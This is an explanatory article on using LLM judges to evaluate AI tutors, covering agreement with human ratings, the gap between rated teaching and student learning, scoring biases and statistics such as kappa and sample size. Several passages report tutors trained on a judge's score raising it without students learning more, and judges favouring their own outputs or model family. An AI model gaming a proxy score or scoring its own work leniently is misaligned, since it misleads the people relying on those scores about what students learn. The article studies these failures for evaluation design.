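# Using LLM judges as proxies for learner outcomes: calibration against human ratings and Goodhart-style failure

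## What an LLM judge stands in for when learning is not measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to score or compare outputs, usually those of another language model. In education, these outputs are mostly replies from an AI tutor, a chatbot that helps students with maths problems, essays or code. Developers use judges because the alternatives are slow. Teachers have to read every reply they rate, and finding out whether students learned means testing them.

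*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes several LLM judges that the non-profit Khan Academy runs on live conversations with its tutor, Khanmigo. One classifies students' messages by how actively the student is thinking, another looks for mathematical errors, and a third flags replies that give the final answer before the student has submitted an attempt.

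None of these measures a learner outcome, which is what students know or can do afterwards without help, measured by a test, a delayed test or a transfer task (a problem of a kind they have not practised). Performance with help can be a poor guide to this outcome. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, summarise an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with open access to GPT-4 did better on practice problems but worse on an exam they sat alone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in data from a maths platform. After generative AI arrived, students took less time to finish problems that AI can solve, and they retained less in later supervised tests.

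A judge score is a proxy, a measure used in place of the one that matters because it is cheaper, faster or the only one available. For example, a team might want to know which of two versions of a maths tutor, A or B, is better. It has 2,000 logged replies, an LLM judge and money for 200 human ratings, but no test scores.

### How a judge produces a score

A program inserts the student's message and the tutor's reply into a fixed prompt that tells the model what to assess and how to format its answer. The program then extracts the score from the text the model generates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Applying such a prompt to the logs would give the team 2,000 scores, which they could average separately for A and B.

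This is pointwise scoring, in which the judge receives one reply and gives it one score. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two replies to the same message and picks the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this as a function $f_{\text{pair}}: (i, r_m, r_n) \mapsto s$, where $i$ is the instruction, $r_m$ and $r_n$ are the two replies, and $s$ is either $m$ or $n$. With pairs, the judge doesn't have to decide what a 7 means, but the result is only a ranking, so one tutor wins even if both are poor. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) accordingly ties pointwise scoring to work that needs an absolute standard, such as grading with a rubric. Pairwise comparison would also be harder for the team to carry out, because its logs hold A's replies to some messages and B's replies to others. To get pairs, it would have to run both versions on the same messages, and no real student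 would respond to the new replies.

In either format, the prompt usually includes a rubric, the written criteria that a judge or a human scores by, and it can also include a reference answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that the idea of a rubric comes from educational measurement, and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the question. With a holistic rubric, the scorer gives one overall verdict ("How good is this reply?"). With an analytic rubric, the scorer rates qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the reply state the final answer?"

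*MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for maths tutors that handle images as well as text, uses a rubric that scores six dimensions separately. One penalises giving the whole solution when the student needed only the next step. The criteria also change from problem to problem, because the reference answers come from what a human instructor explained at that point in a video.

### Two substitutions

A team that reports an LLM judge's average scores as evidence about learning is making two substitutions. The judge's scores stand in for human ratings of teaching, and those ratings stand in for learning. A human rating here is a score that a teacher, expert or trained annotator gives to the same material the judge scores. Either substitution can fail even if the other is sound.

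The link between judge and human ratings is the easier one to check, and sometimes it is strong. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with an average of 35 months of maths tutoring experience rated responses that an LLM had also scored, and the two sets of scores for overall quality had a linear correlation of 0.775. But agreement on one quality does not guarantee agreement on another. At Khan Academy, the judge for mathematical errors missed 41% of the errors that human experts had identified, while the judge for student engagement missed 17% of its cases.

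LLM judges can also make mistakes that a teacher would find odd. *LLM-As-A-Judge* (Burleigh, 2025) describes a case from The Learning Agency, whose staff used a GPT model to rate tutoring sessions. One session ended with the student's final answer and no reply from the tutor. The model rated the session "Good" and treated the missing reply as well-judged restraint.

The link from human ratings to learning gets much less scrutiny, partly because an experienced teacher's rating seems like a direct measure of learning. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this link can be weak. It measured how much students improved on questions from the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, after an hour of tutoring by various AI models. Separately, expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems by the same models, and a set of text rules counted teaching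 moves in the transcripts. Some models that ranked poorly on these measures of teaching still produced gains at the level of human tutoring. The experts did not rate the live conversations, so this is only partial evidence against ratings of tutoring. It does show that experts can prefer one model's teaching materials to another's without that model's students learning more.

*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) reports a different kind of mismatch, in feedback on more than 20,000 essay drafts by learners of English. Teachers rated the AI's comments favorably, with means between 4 and 5, and students gave them more likes than dislikes. But the teachers' ratings and the students' reactions showed no significant overlap on individual comments. Neither the ratings nor the likes measure learning, and there were no paired tests before and after, so the study can't show which group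 was the better guide to what students learned.

One reason for the weak link is that raters and rubrics mostly assess the tutor's half of the conversation. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,490 chats from nine datasets, using a judge to score how much scaffolding the tutor offered (guidance in graduated steps, with the answer held back) and how far the student took it up. Students mostly followed the scaffolding in benchmark dialogues but took up less of it in real deployments, where they often skipped the tutor's question and continued with their own. Neagu and colleagues argue that this need not be bad for the student, who may have a different goal from the tutor's. But a hint doesn't help a student who ignores it, even if every rater gives it full marks.

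It is tempting to think that a strong first link makes up for a doubtful second one. The arithmetic of correlations says otherwise. Write $r_{JH}$ for the correlation between judge and human ratings and $r_{HL}$ for the correlation between human ratings and learning. The correlation between judge scores and learning can then lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{JH}\,r_{HL} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{JH}^2)(1-r_{HL}^2)}.$$

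If the judge's correlation with human ratings is 0.775, as above, and human ratings correlate 0.3 with learning, the judge's correlation with learning could be anything from −0.37 to 0.84. It is guaranteed to be positive only if the correlation between human ratings and learning exceeds 0.63. The extremes are unlikely in practice, but the team cannot work out the judge's correlation with learning from the other two correlations, so someone has to measure it directly.

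### Why learning usually goes unmeasured

*StudentBench* illustrates how much work it takes to measure learning. Northcutt and colleagues invited about 70,000 students and had 2,383 left after two months and a series of quality filters. Each took a 27-question test, spent an hour with a tutor or in a control group, and took a second test. People who had written real GRE exams wrote new questions, because the old ones might have been in the models' training data. Even this study measured only immediate gains, because checking retention months later would have required more recruitment and follow-up, and the researchers feared that the tutors would be out of date before the results appeared.

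The numbers are worse for a team that wants to compare two versions of one tutor. In *StudentBench* the gap between AI tutoring and no tutoring at all was 6.15 percentage points, or roughly 0.38 standard deviations of the learning gains. A and B will probably differ by much less than a tutor differs from no tutor. Suppose the true difference is 0.1 standard deviations, which is less than half a question on that test. The usual formula for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ at the 5% level is

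$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

students per group. With $d = 0.1$ that comes to about 1,570 for each version, or more than 3,100 altogether. (Adjusting for students' earlier scores would bring the figure down somewhat.)

Trials in schools take even longer and can provide little evidence about the quality of the tutor's replies. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year experiment with Khanmigo that found gains similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. The median student messaged the tutor on only a third of the days they practised. With so little use, it is hard to tell whether students would have learned more from better replies. Khan Academy's live metrics, by comparison, move within one or two weeks of a change.

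So most studies stop earlier. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) audited 88 studies of conversational LLM tutors, published mainly between 2022 and August 2026. They classified each study by the highest of five levels its evidence reached, and coded ambiguous cases conservatively.

| Level | What the evidence concerns | Studies that stop here | Studies that reach at least this level |
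|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component of the tutor, or single responses | 12 | 88 |
| E2 | Pedagogical quality | 49 | 76 |
| E3 | Later tasks or students' behaviour in the interaction | 17 | 27 |
| E4 | Learning gains of real learners | 9 | 10 |
| E5 | Transfer or delayed retention | 1 | 1 |

More than half of the studies stop at E2, the level that judge scores and human ratings of teaching can supply. Adak and colleagues warn against reading the counts as failure rates. Many of the papers propose ways to model students or evaluate tutors and never claimed to show that anyone learned. The levels also don't rank research quality, since a careful E2 study can be better run than a weak E4 one. A fairer denominator may be the 34 studies that reported some consequence for the learner or the task. Ten of those measured human learning, and one reached E5.

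The experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues included more than 6,000 middle-school students in 20 schools. Some students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on. Among students without the AI tutor, this rule raised the share who achieved such a streak in the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but it made no detectable difference on a test one week later. So even a measure that seems much closer to learning than an LLM judge's rating of a tutor's reply can improve without a detectable gain in learning.

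Research on AI in schools more broadly shows the same pattern. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), a Stanford review from November, found 52 studies that could support causal claims, up from 20 in March. Walker, Fesler and colleagues report that the repository behind the review held 1,686 papers.

### Three uses of a score

How much this should worry the team depends on how it uses the judge's numbers. If it only wants to describe a tutor, for instance by reporting that B gives away the answer in 8% of its replies, the judge has to match human ratings on similar replies to within a known margin. The 200 human ratings can provide much of the evidence for that. Because the claim is about the tutor's behaviour, the team doesn't need evidence about learning unless the claim becomes "B teaches well".

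When a team uses a judge to choose between versions A and B, scoring every reply half a point too high does no harm, because the error cancels when the team subtracts one average from the other. Errors that differ between the versions do bias the comparison, as they would if B wrote longer replies and the judge favoured length. The team presumably wants the version from which students learn more, so it also needs some reason to believe that a gain in the score goes with a gain in learning.

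Khan Academy's experiments show that choosing a measure can be awkward even with good instruments. In one, the developers cut back the guidance that a helper program passed to the tutor. Replies that gave away the final answer fell by 85.5%, and students' cognitive engagement, as scored by another judge, fell by 18%. Udeshi and colleagues thought engagement fell because students were asking for answers they no longer got, and considered the new variant to be working more as intended. They may well be right, but their list of statistically significant changes does not include next-item correctness, the share of following questions that students get right on their own. That is Khan Academy's primary measure of success for this feature and the closest thing in the experiment to a learner outcome.

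Training a tutor on an LLM judge's score is the most demanding use of that score. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes a line of work that already does this, rewarding tutors for moves the judge scores as good scaffolding in conversations with simulated students (language models that play the learner). Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A tutor trained on a judge's score can raise that score without its students learning more, and they may even learn less.

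The team's 200 human ratings offer little protection against this, because they describe replies from before the training, and training is meant to change the replies. The judge would have to be right about kinds of reply that no human has rated yet. Checking for learning is therefore especially important when a tutor is trained. In the study-by-study coding that Adak and colleagues published, 15 of the 88 studies trained or optimised a tutor, but only one of the 15 measured learning gains in real students. That study, by Chung and colleagues, used training to choose each student's next practice problem and did not change the wording of the tutor's replies.

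## Choosing what the judge scores

Before the team runs its judge, it has to decide which quality to score, whether to score replies or whole sessions, whether to ask for absolute scores or comparisons, and what to put in the prompt. These decisions can affect the results more than the tutoring does. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) scored the same 2,250 maths dialogues with three criteria: a strict match to the expected answer, a looser check that extracts the number, and an LLM judge calibrated to human ratings. The tutors' measured success at correcting misconceptions ranged from 42.1% to 81.3% depending on the criterion.

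### Helpfulness is the wrong quality

A reply that solves the problem for the student is helpful in the ordinary sense of the word, so a judge asked to score helpfulness, as many general-purpose judge prompts do, may score it highly. To check how much this matters for its own judge, the team can collect some replies that give the answer and some that guide the student towards it, have the judge score them all for helpfulness, and measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

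One measure of separation is Cliff's delta. Take the score $X$ of a random guiding reply and the score $Y$ of a random reply that gives the answer. Then

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y).$$

The value runs from −1 to 1, and at either end the two sets of scores do not overlap. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), a study of physics students' views of LLMs, gives the usual cut-offs: above 0.15 is small, above 0.33 is medium and above 0.47 is large.

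If the helpfulness scores had a delta of 0.10, for example, a guiding reply would outscore an answer-giving one in only 55% of random pairings, counting ties as half a win. The scores would be of little use for telling which tutor guides its students.

A judge should do better with a rubric that specifically covers guidance than with one that covers only whether the tutor was "helpful". This is unsurprising if the rubric is little more than a check on whether the tutor gave the answer away, but the prompt still has to specify the difference the team cares about, which the word "helpful" doesn't do.

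In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) found a gap between models' ability to solve problems and their ability to teach. They trained a small reward model to score tutoring replies, using pairs in which the better reply guided the student and the worse one usually gave away more of the answer. They then counted how often it scored an AI tutor's reply higher than the one a human teacher had written at the same point in the conversation.

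| Model | Accuracy at solving problems | Win rate against teachers | Win rate in longer dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised for mathematical reasoning, solved 88% of the problems but almost never beat a teacher. The smallest Llama solved far fewer but guided students in short dialogues as well as any model tested. Macina and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between expertise and pedagogy, but LearnLM, which Google trained for teaching, did well at both. A prompt listing good teaching behaviours raised GPT-4o's win rate from 0.50 to 0.82. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the results still show that a team can't infer teaching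 quality from accuracy. In *Beyond Helpfulness*, Yao, Zheng and Li propose using the gap between a model's solving and pedagogy scores as a separate diagnostic.

*MathTutorBench* also tested the scorers, using 482 pairs in which an expert teacher had revised a novice's reply. Reward models trained on general preferences picked the expert's version only slightly more often than chance. Prompted LLM judges picked it less than 70% of the time, even when the prompt listed the teaching criteria, while the small reward model trained on teaching data picked it 84% of the time. An off-the-shelf scorer of "good responses" is therefore a poor starting point for the team.

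### Good help depends on the moment

A judge that scores scaffolding instead of helpfulness will reward a hint even when the student didn't need one. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, introduces a benchmark called TutorMoments to address this problem. Experienced maths teachers read transcripts of human tutors working with children in grades 2 to 7. They marked moments that called for scaffolding and moments that called for "rigor", meaning a harder demand, such as asking the student to explain a correct answer. The teachers' majority label became the standard for each moment, according to Ai2, the institute that led the work.

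The researchers replayed 260 moments of each kind with seven language models as the tutor, using three tutor turns and two simulated student turns per replay. With a plain prompt to tutor well, GPT 5.5 pushed for rigor without over-scaffolding (giving more help than needed) in 4.6% of the moments that called for rigor, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 20.8%. When the prompt explained the trade-off between support and challenge, the figures rose to 53.1% and 83.1%. The human tutors scored 18.2%, but the comparison is unfair to them because the teachers had deliberately picked missed opportunities.

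With the plain prompt, GPT 5.5 over-scaffolded in about 83% of all moments. A judge that rewards scaffolding everywhere would miss most of these cases, because much of the help would look like patient teaching if the judge didn't know whether the student needed it.

The benchmark has a loophole: a tutor that both scaffolds and pushes for rigor within three turns gets credit whether the moment calls for scaffolding or rigor. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much each tutor's mix of moves differed between the two kinds of moment, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the mixes are identical. For Claude Opus 4.8, the divergence was about 0.18 under both prompts, even though its rigor score quadrupled. It seems to have pushed for rigor more often at both kinds of moment without getting much better at choosing when to do so.

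Teachers don't always agree on the standard either. When several teachers commented on whether a moment suited scaffolding, they all agreed 68% of the time, and 63% of the time for rigor. Zhang and colleagues also haven't tested whether students learn more from tutors that score well.

Some of the teachers' time might therefore be better spent labelling what a moment called for than rating the reply. The judge can then answer a narrow yes-or-no question about the reply. Learning Commons publishes a judge of this sort for feedback on student work. It scores only whether the feedback withholds answers, partly by checking whether it leaves the core thinking to the student.

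The team can divide the question only so finely, because rare behaviours are hard to measure. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) sorted an AI tutor's replies in a university course by how much help they gave. The levels with the least help were rare in both the full data and the sample that humans checked, so the study advises caution about its estimates for them. If a behaviour appears in 2% of replies, the team's 200 human ratings will contain about four examples.

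### Reply, session or sequence of sessions

Scoring single replies takes little compute, but it misses faults that only appear over several turns. A guiding question that works very well the first time may be useless the third time, when the student has already said that they don't understand it. In MathTutorBench, most of the general models did worse relative to the human teachers in longer dialogues, so a team that scored only opening replies would overrate them. TutorMoments scores three tutor turns together because a strategy such as breaking a problem into steps rarely fits into one.

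Scoring longer stretches also includes the student's half of the conversation. Neagu and colleagues had a judge rate every turn for scaffolding and for the student's uptake of it, then averaged the ratings over each chat. On a scale from −1 (the student sets the agenda) to 1 (the student follows the tutor), average uptake ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across the four benchmark datasets. It was 0.30 and 0.36 in two deployed university chatbots designed to scaffold, and just below zero in two that were not.

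The comparison is imperfect because the benchmarks consist of school-level maths and literacy, while most of the deployments served university students, who may be more independent. A third scaffolding chatbot, from Khan Academy, had an uptake of 0.68, but its dataset was filtered for good examples. Still, the figures undermine the assumption that better scaffolding leads to higher uptake. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.35 across the deployed scaffolding chatbots and 0.02 in the benchmarks, partly because uptake in the benchmarks hardly varied. If B scaffolds more than A, the team should check separately whether B's students respond.

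Whole sessions are harder for an LLM judge to reduce to one number, and people may be better at it. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), Google's LearnLM team had 189 educators role-play learners with two models in turn, and 206 experts judged which model had supported the learner better.

The choice of unit also affects how much evidence the team really has. Replies from one session resemble each other, since they share a student and a problem. If each session contributes $m$ replies whose scores have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ replies carry about as much information as

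$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten replies per session and a correlation of 0.2, the team's 2,000 replies are worth about 714. For the same reason it should draw its 200 replies for human rating from 200 different sessions if it can.

Some qualities only show up across sessions, such as whether the tutor withdraws support as the student improves. To score them, the team would need logs that follow the same students over time and a rule for where a session ends. Neagu and colleagues found that students in real deployments left chats and returned after long gaps, or changed topic halfway through, so one logged chat may hold several sessions.

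### Absolute scores or comparisons

Absolute scores suit the team's logs because A and B answered different students, but they are vulnerable to leniency, a judge's tendency to score everything too high. In *Elmes* (2026), which compared LLM judges on educational tasks, GPT-4.1 gave Gemini 2.5 an average of 4.884 out of 5 for explaining knowledge and 5.000 for writing questions based on scenarios. If a judge is equally lenient towards A and B, the leniency cancels out when their scores are compared, but only while both scores are well below the maximum. Near the maximum, the better tutor has little or no room to score higher, so a real difference shrinks or disappears. Yes-or-no questions about specific faults are less prone to this problem than a general mark out of 5.

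Comparisons avoid the ceiling and can lead to a different conclusion about the same judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied how models judge their own medical answers. One GPT judge, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 0–5 scale than other judges scored them, yet it ranked its own answer above 93.7% of the competitors. Terra was generally a strict marker, so its favouritism didn't show in the scores it gave itself. The study therefore relies mainly on ranks, which don't depend on how generously a judge uses the scale.

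To get pairs to compare, the team could replay logged conversations up to a chosen point and let A and B each continue, as TutorMoments does, but a simulated student would have to answer them. The team could also compare each logged reply with a teacher's reply to the same message, following the *MathTutorBench* design. The student's actual response would still be usable, but someone would have to write the teacher's replies.

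### What the judge sees

A judge can only assess whether a hint was timely if the judge's prompt includes the conversation. Neagu and colleagues supplied the whole chat up to the turn being judged. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which uses judges to train a tutor, supplies the problem, the correct answer and the transcript as the student saw it, without the tutor's hidden reasoning. Including that reasoning would let the judge give credit for help the tutor planned but didn't give.

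The judge's prompt should also leave out which version wrote the reply, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels naming a reply's author shift judges' verdicts. If the question is about the reply itself, it makes sense to leave out the student's next message too. Otherwise the judge may mark a good hint down because the student ignored it.

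A judge may not use all the material it is given, which matters for maths problems with diagrams. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that were given images. Their accuracy was above 65% on data where the more informative answer was usually the right one, but fell to slightly above chance on data rebalanced so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time.

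### Biases that do not cancel

Whatever the team asks the judge, the verdict will partly reflect features unrelated to teaching, and A and B may differ in those features.

Length is a likely source of bias in a judge's scores. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of text and images are even more vulnerable to verbosity than to the order of the replies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared LLM and human ratings of how verbose various models were. The LLM ratings correlated at 0.87 with raw length, and the human ratings at 0.44. Because these were ratings of verbosity, not quality, they show that LLM judges track length closely but not that they reward it. Rewarding length would be a particular problem in tutoring, because a tutor can lengthen a reply by explaining what the student should have worked out.

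*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measures length bias on pairs of replies that humans have already judged. It subtracts the judge's accuracy where the shorter reply is better from its accuracy where the longer one is better. A result near zero means that length has little effect. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) limits the effect of length when testing other biases by keeping only pairs in which the length ratio between the rejected and the preferred reply is at most two.

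Comparisons are subject to position bias, in which the order of the replies affects the verdict. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open-weight families judge pairs of replies in both orders. The judges chose the first reply 77.8% of the time, and in 55.4% of pairs the winner changed when the order did. Random inconsistency alone can't push the rate of changed winners above 50%, so the order must have influenced the verdicts. These were older models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and the team should measure its own judge's position bias before assuming it is this large.

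If the team always put A first, a judge like this would make A the winner. Randomising the order removes A's advantage but shrinks the measured difference between A and B. Suppose B would win 60% of pairs judged on content, and position alone decides 55.4% of them. B's observed win rate is then about 54.5%, and the team needs roughly five times as many pairs to detect it. Running both orders and counting reversals as ties is the more common remedy, but it too discards any real preference in the tied pairs, as Awuni and colleagues note.

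The same study measured own-family preference, the extra support a judge gives to replies from its own model family. The naive method asks whether, say, a Qwen judge prefers Qwen's replies to those of other families. That confuses bias with quality, because Qwen's replies may really be better. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the replies fixed and changed the judge. Where $P(j,f)$ is the average support that judges from family $j$ give to replies from family $f$, the preference is

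$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f).$$

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's replies a support of 0.620, while the other three judges gave them 0.544 on average, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. Yi had the same lift, although the naive method had made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral. The lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families and persisted after the researchers controlled for length and for human judgments of quality.

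This should mostly cancel out if A and B run on the same base model and differ only in their prompts. If B has moved to the judge's own family, the team can expect B to gain several points for no educational reason, and it should use a judge from a family that neither tutor uses. Comparisons with human teachers have the same problem. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that an LLM judge scored teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and LLM feedback higher. In *Elmes*, Gemini misread a question while tutoring, and most of the other judges marked it down severely. Judging its own session, Gemini gave itself 4.008, more than any other judge did and slightly above the human experts' 3.936 for the qualities unrelated to the error.

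### What code can count

A program can measure some of what the team cares about without any of these biases. Answer leakage, in which the tutor gives away the solution that the student was meant to work out, is the clearest case. For a maths problem with a known answer, code can search the transcript for that answer and check whether the tutor or the student wrote it first. *EduGuard* (2026), a tutor for programming courses, uses rules that flag complete runnable code, final answers without reasoning and step-by-step completion of an assignment. It reports

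$$L = \frac{\text{leakage violations}}{\text{prompts where only hints were allowed}}.$$

Using all replies as the denominator would distort the comparison if A's students ask for more worked examples than B's and worked examples are allowed.

A coded check detects only what its programmer anticipated. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) defines leakage to include equivalent forms, so a tutor who offers "20 + 4" when the student should be finding 2 × 12 has leaked the answer. *The Assistance Dilemma* goes further and counts a question that performs the key step, such as asking what you get when you factor out *x*. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) acknowledges that its rule-based detector misses solutions written in prose, split across code blocks or translated into another programming language, and uses an LLM judge to catch some of them.

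Most leaks may well be partial. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) classified help from people and LLMs by how much of the solution it revealed. LLMs revealed the full solution in 14.2% of cases, compared with 5.4% for people. In another 45.1% of cases, LLMs narrowed the problem so far that little was left to solve, compared with 29.7% for people. Searching for the final answer would find most of the full solutions but few of these partial leaks. The team could count explicit leaks with code, use a judge for the subtler ones and report the two rates separately, so that changing the judge doesn't affect the explicit-leak rate.

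Independent student work is the other natural candidate. Logs can show whether a student attempted the problem before asking for help, how many steps they wrote, and whether they got the next problem right alone, which is Khan Academy's primary measure. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) compared tutors partly by whether a piece of work reached the workspace, which happened in 48.1% of sessions with one tutor and 23.7% with another. Because a tutor can supply the work, the team's logs must also record who produced it before the team can count it as independent.

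Countable features of the tutor's style deserve more suspicion. *The Tutoring Effectiveness Index* (Shim and Lee, 2026) proposes an index that combines four signals without a judge, including how often the tutor ends with a question. A tutor that writes out the whole solution and then asks "Does that make sense?" would score well on that signal.

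## Collecting human ratings and measuring agreement with them

Suppose the team settles on a narrow question, "Is the reply correct?", and wants to know whether its judge answers as a careful teacher would. It can compare the judge's answers with its 200 human ratings. How good the judge looks can depend on who gives the ratings, which replies they cover and how the team summarises the disagreements.

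### Collecting the ratings

Agreement with human ratings is agreement with the particular people who gave them. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) introduced MRBench, a benchmark of 1,596 replies by human and AI tutors to students' maths mistakes. The four annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer science but didn't need teaching experience, because the aim was to judge the replies as a user of the tutor might. Such annotators seem fine for checking school arithmetic, but less suitable for judging whether a hint would help a confused twelve-year-old. It would be worth paying maths teachers to judge that.

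The team must also decide how many people rate each reply. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, six tutors rated each reply from 0 to 10. The study measured their reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. For the average of six tutors, it was 0.81 in one set of replies and 0.77 in another. The Spearman–Brown formula links the reliability of one rater, $r_1$, to that of an average over $k$ raters:

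$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}.$$

A reliability of 0.79 for six tutors implies about 0.39 for one, so most of the variation in a single tutor's scores was noise or personal taste.

This noise makes a judge look worse than it is. In that study, the LLM's scores had a correlation of 0.775 with the average of six tutors' ratings. The correlation with a single tutor's ratings would have been only about 0.54, assuming that the tutors' errors were unrelated to the judge's. A team that blamed its judge for the lower figure might spend weeks rewriting a prompt that was working well.

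With 200 ratings, the team could get six ratings per reply for only 33 replies. One rating per reply would cover 200 replies, but the team couldn't tell whether a disagreement was the judge's mistake or the teacher's. Maurya and colleagues compromised by dividing 192 dialogues among the annotators and having two people rate 40 of them. Similarly, the team could collect ratings for 160 replies, with two teachers each for 40 of them and one teacher each for the other 120.

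Before the main round, Maurya and colleagues gave their four annotators interactive training, a quiz with feedback and written guidelines with examples. All four then rated the same eight dialogues as a pilot. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a later round of rating for an extended version of MRBench. Six organisers rated the same 83 replies and discussed their disagreements before rating the rest. Agreement measured after such a discussion no longer shows how well teachers would agree if they rated independently.

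Raters shouldn't know which version of the tutor wrote a reply or how the judge scored it. Removing the names may not be enough, because a teacher who reads a hundred replies might start to recognise a tutor's style. In one track of the BEA 2025 competition, the best program identified almost perfectly which of nine tutors had written a reply. The team can show A's and B's replies in random order and ask the teachers afterwards whether they could guess which was which.

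The scale also needs to separate good work from very good work. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 20 teachers rated lesson activities by choosing between plain-language descriptions of each quality level. The three systems that wrote the activities had average totals between 9.05 and 10.05 out of 11, and most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the same teachers' written comments clearly favoured one system. Adding a comment box takes little effort and may reveal differences that the scale misses.

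### Choosing replies and holding some back

The sample has to cover the whole range of quality. If nearly all the replies are good, the ratings provide little evidence about whether the judge can spot bad ones. *MMTutorBench* addressed a similar issue in one of its checks on human agreement by oversampling hard problems, which made up 66% of the 100 items in that check but only 5.6% of the full benchmark.

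The team could oversample replies that are likely to be wrong, such as those an arithmetic checker flags. It shouldn't rely on the judge's own fail marks to find them, because the errors the judge misses are all among the replies it passes. The team needs to record each reply's chance of selection and weight each rated reply by one over that chance when estimating a rate for all 2,000 replies. Without the weights, the estimate would overstate how often the tutor makes mistakes.

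Developers should set aside some human ratings until the judge's prompt is final. A developer who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with 200 ratings will usually overestimate its agreement on new replies. In *LexiLogic at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, for example, Bhattacharyya, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether a tutor's reply located the student's mistake. They chose which stage of training to report using 50 dialogues they had set aside. The chosen model scored 0.68 on those dialogues, where 1 is perfect, but 0.48 on the competition's hidden test. For the three other teaching qualities, the two scores were within 0.02 of each other. The drop may have had other causes too, but the team would not have known about it without the hidden test.

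### The trouble with 88% agreement

For simplicity, suppose the prompt is already final and the team has spent its budget on one rating for each of 200 randomly chosen replies. The results are:

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 170 | 16 | 186 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of replies on which the judge and the human give the same verdict, here 176 out of 200, or 88%. A judge that passed every reply without reading it would do slightly better, agreeing with the human on 178 replies, or 89%.

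Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each passes a reply:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge passes 93% of replies and the human 89%, so

$$p_e = 0.93 \times 0.89 + 0.07 \times 0.11 \approx 0.835$$

and

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.88 - 0.835}{1 - 0.835} \approx 0.27.$$

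A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge that passes everything gets exactly 0.

Kappa is low because both raters pass most replies, so chance alone would produce 83.5% agreement. The judge is useful only if it catches replies that should fail, and it caught just 6 of the 22 that the human failed. If the team wants to keep wrong maths away from students, this catch rate is the number that matters, and the 88% agreement rate doesn't show it.

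Lopsided data can lower kappa even when a judge's error rates stay the same. A judge that is right about 95% of good replies and 95% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.90 if half the replies are bad, but only 0.41 if 2% are. Kappas from samples with different shares of bad replies therefore aren't comparable. The judge in the table would have a low kappa even with balanced data. If half the replies were bad and it made errors at the same rates, its kappa would be about 0.23 and its raw agreement would fall to 61%.

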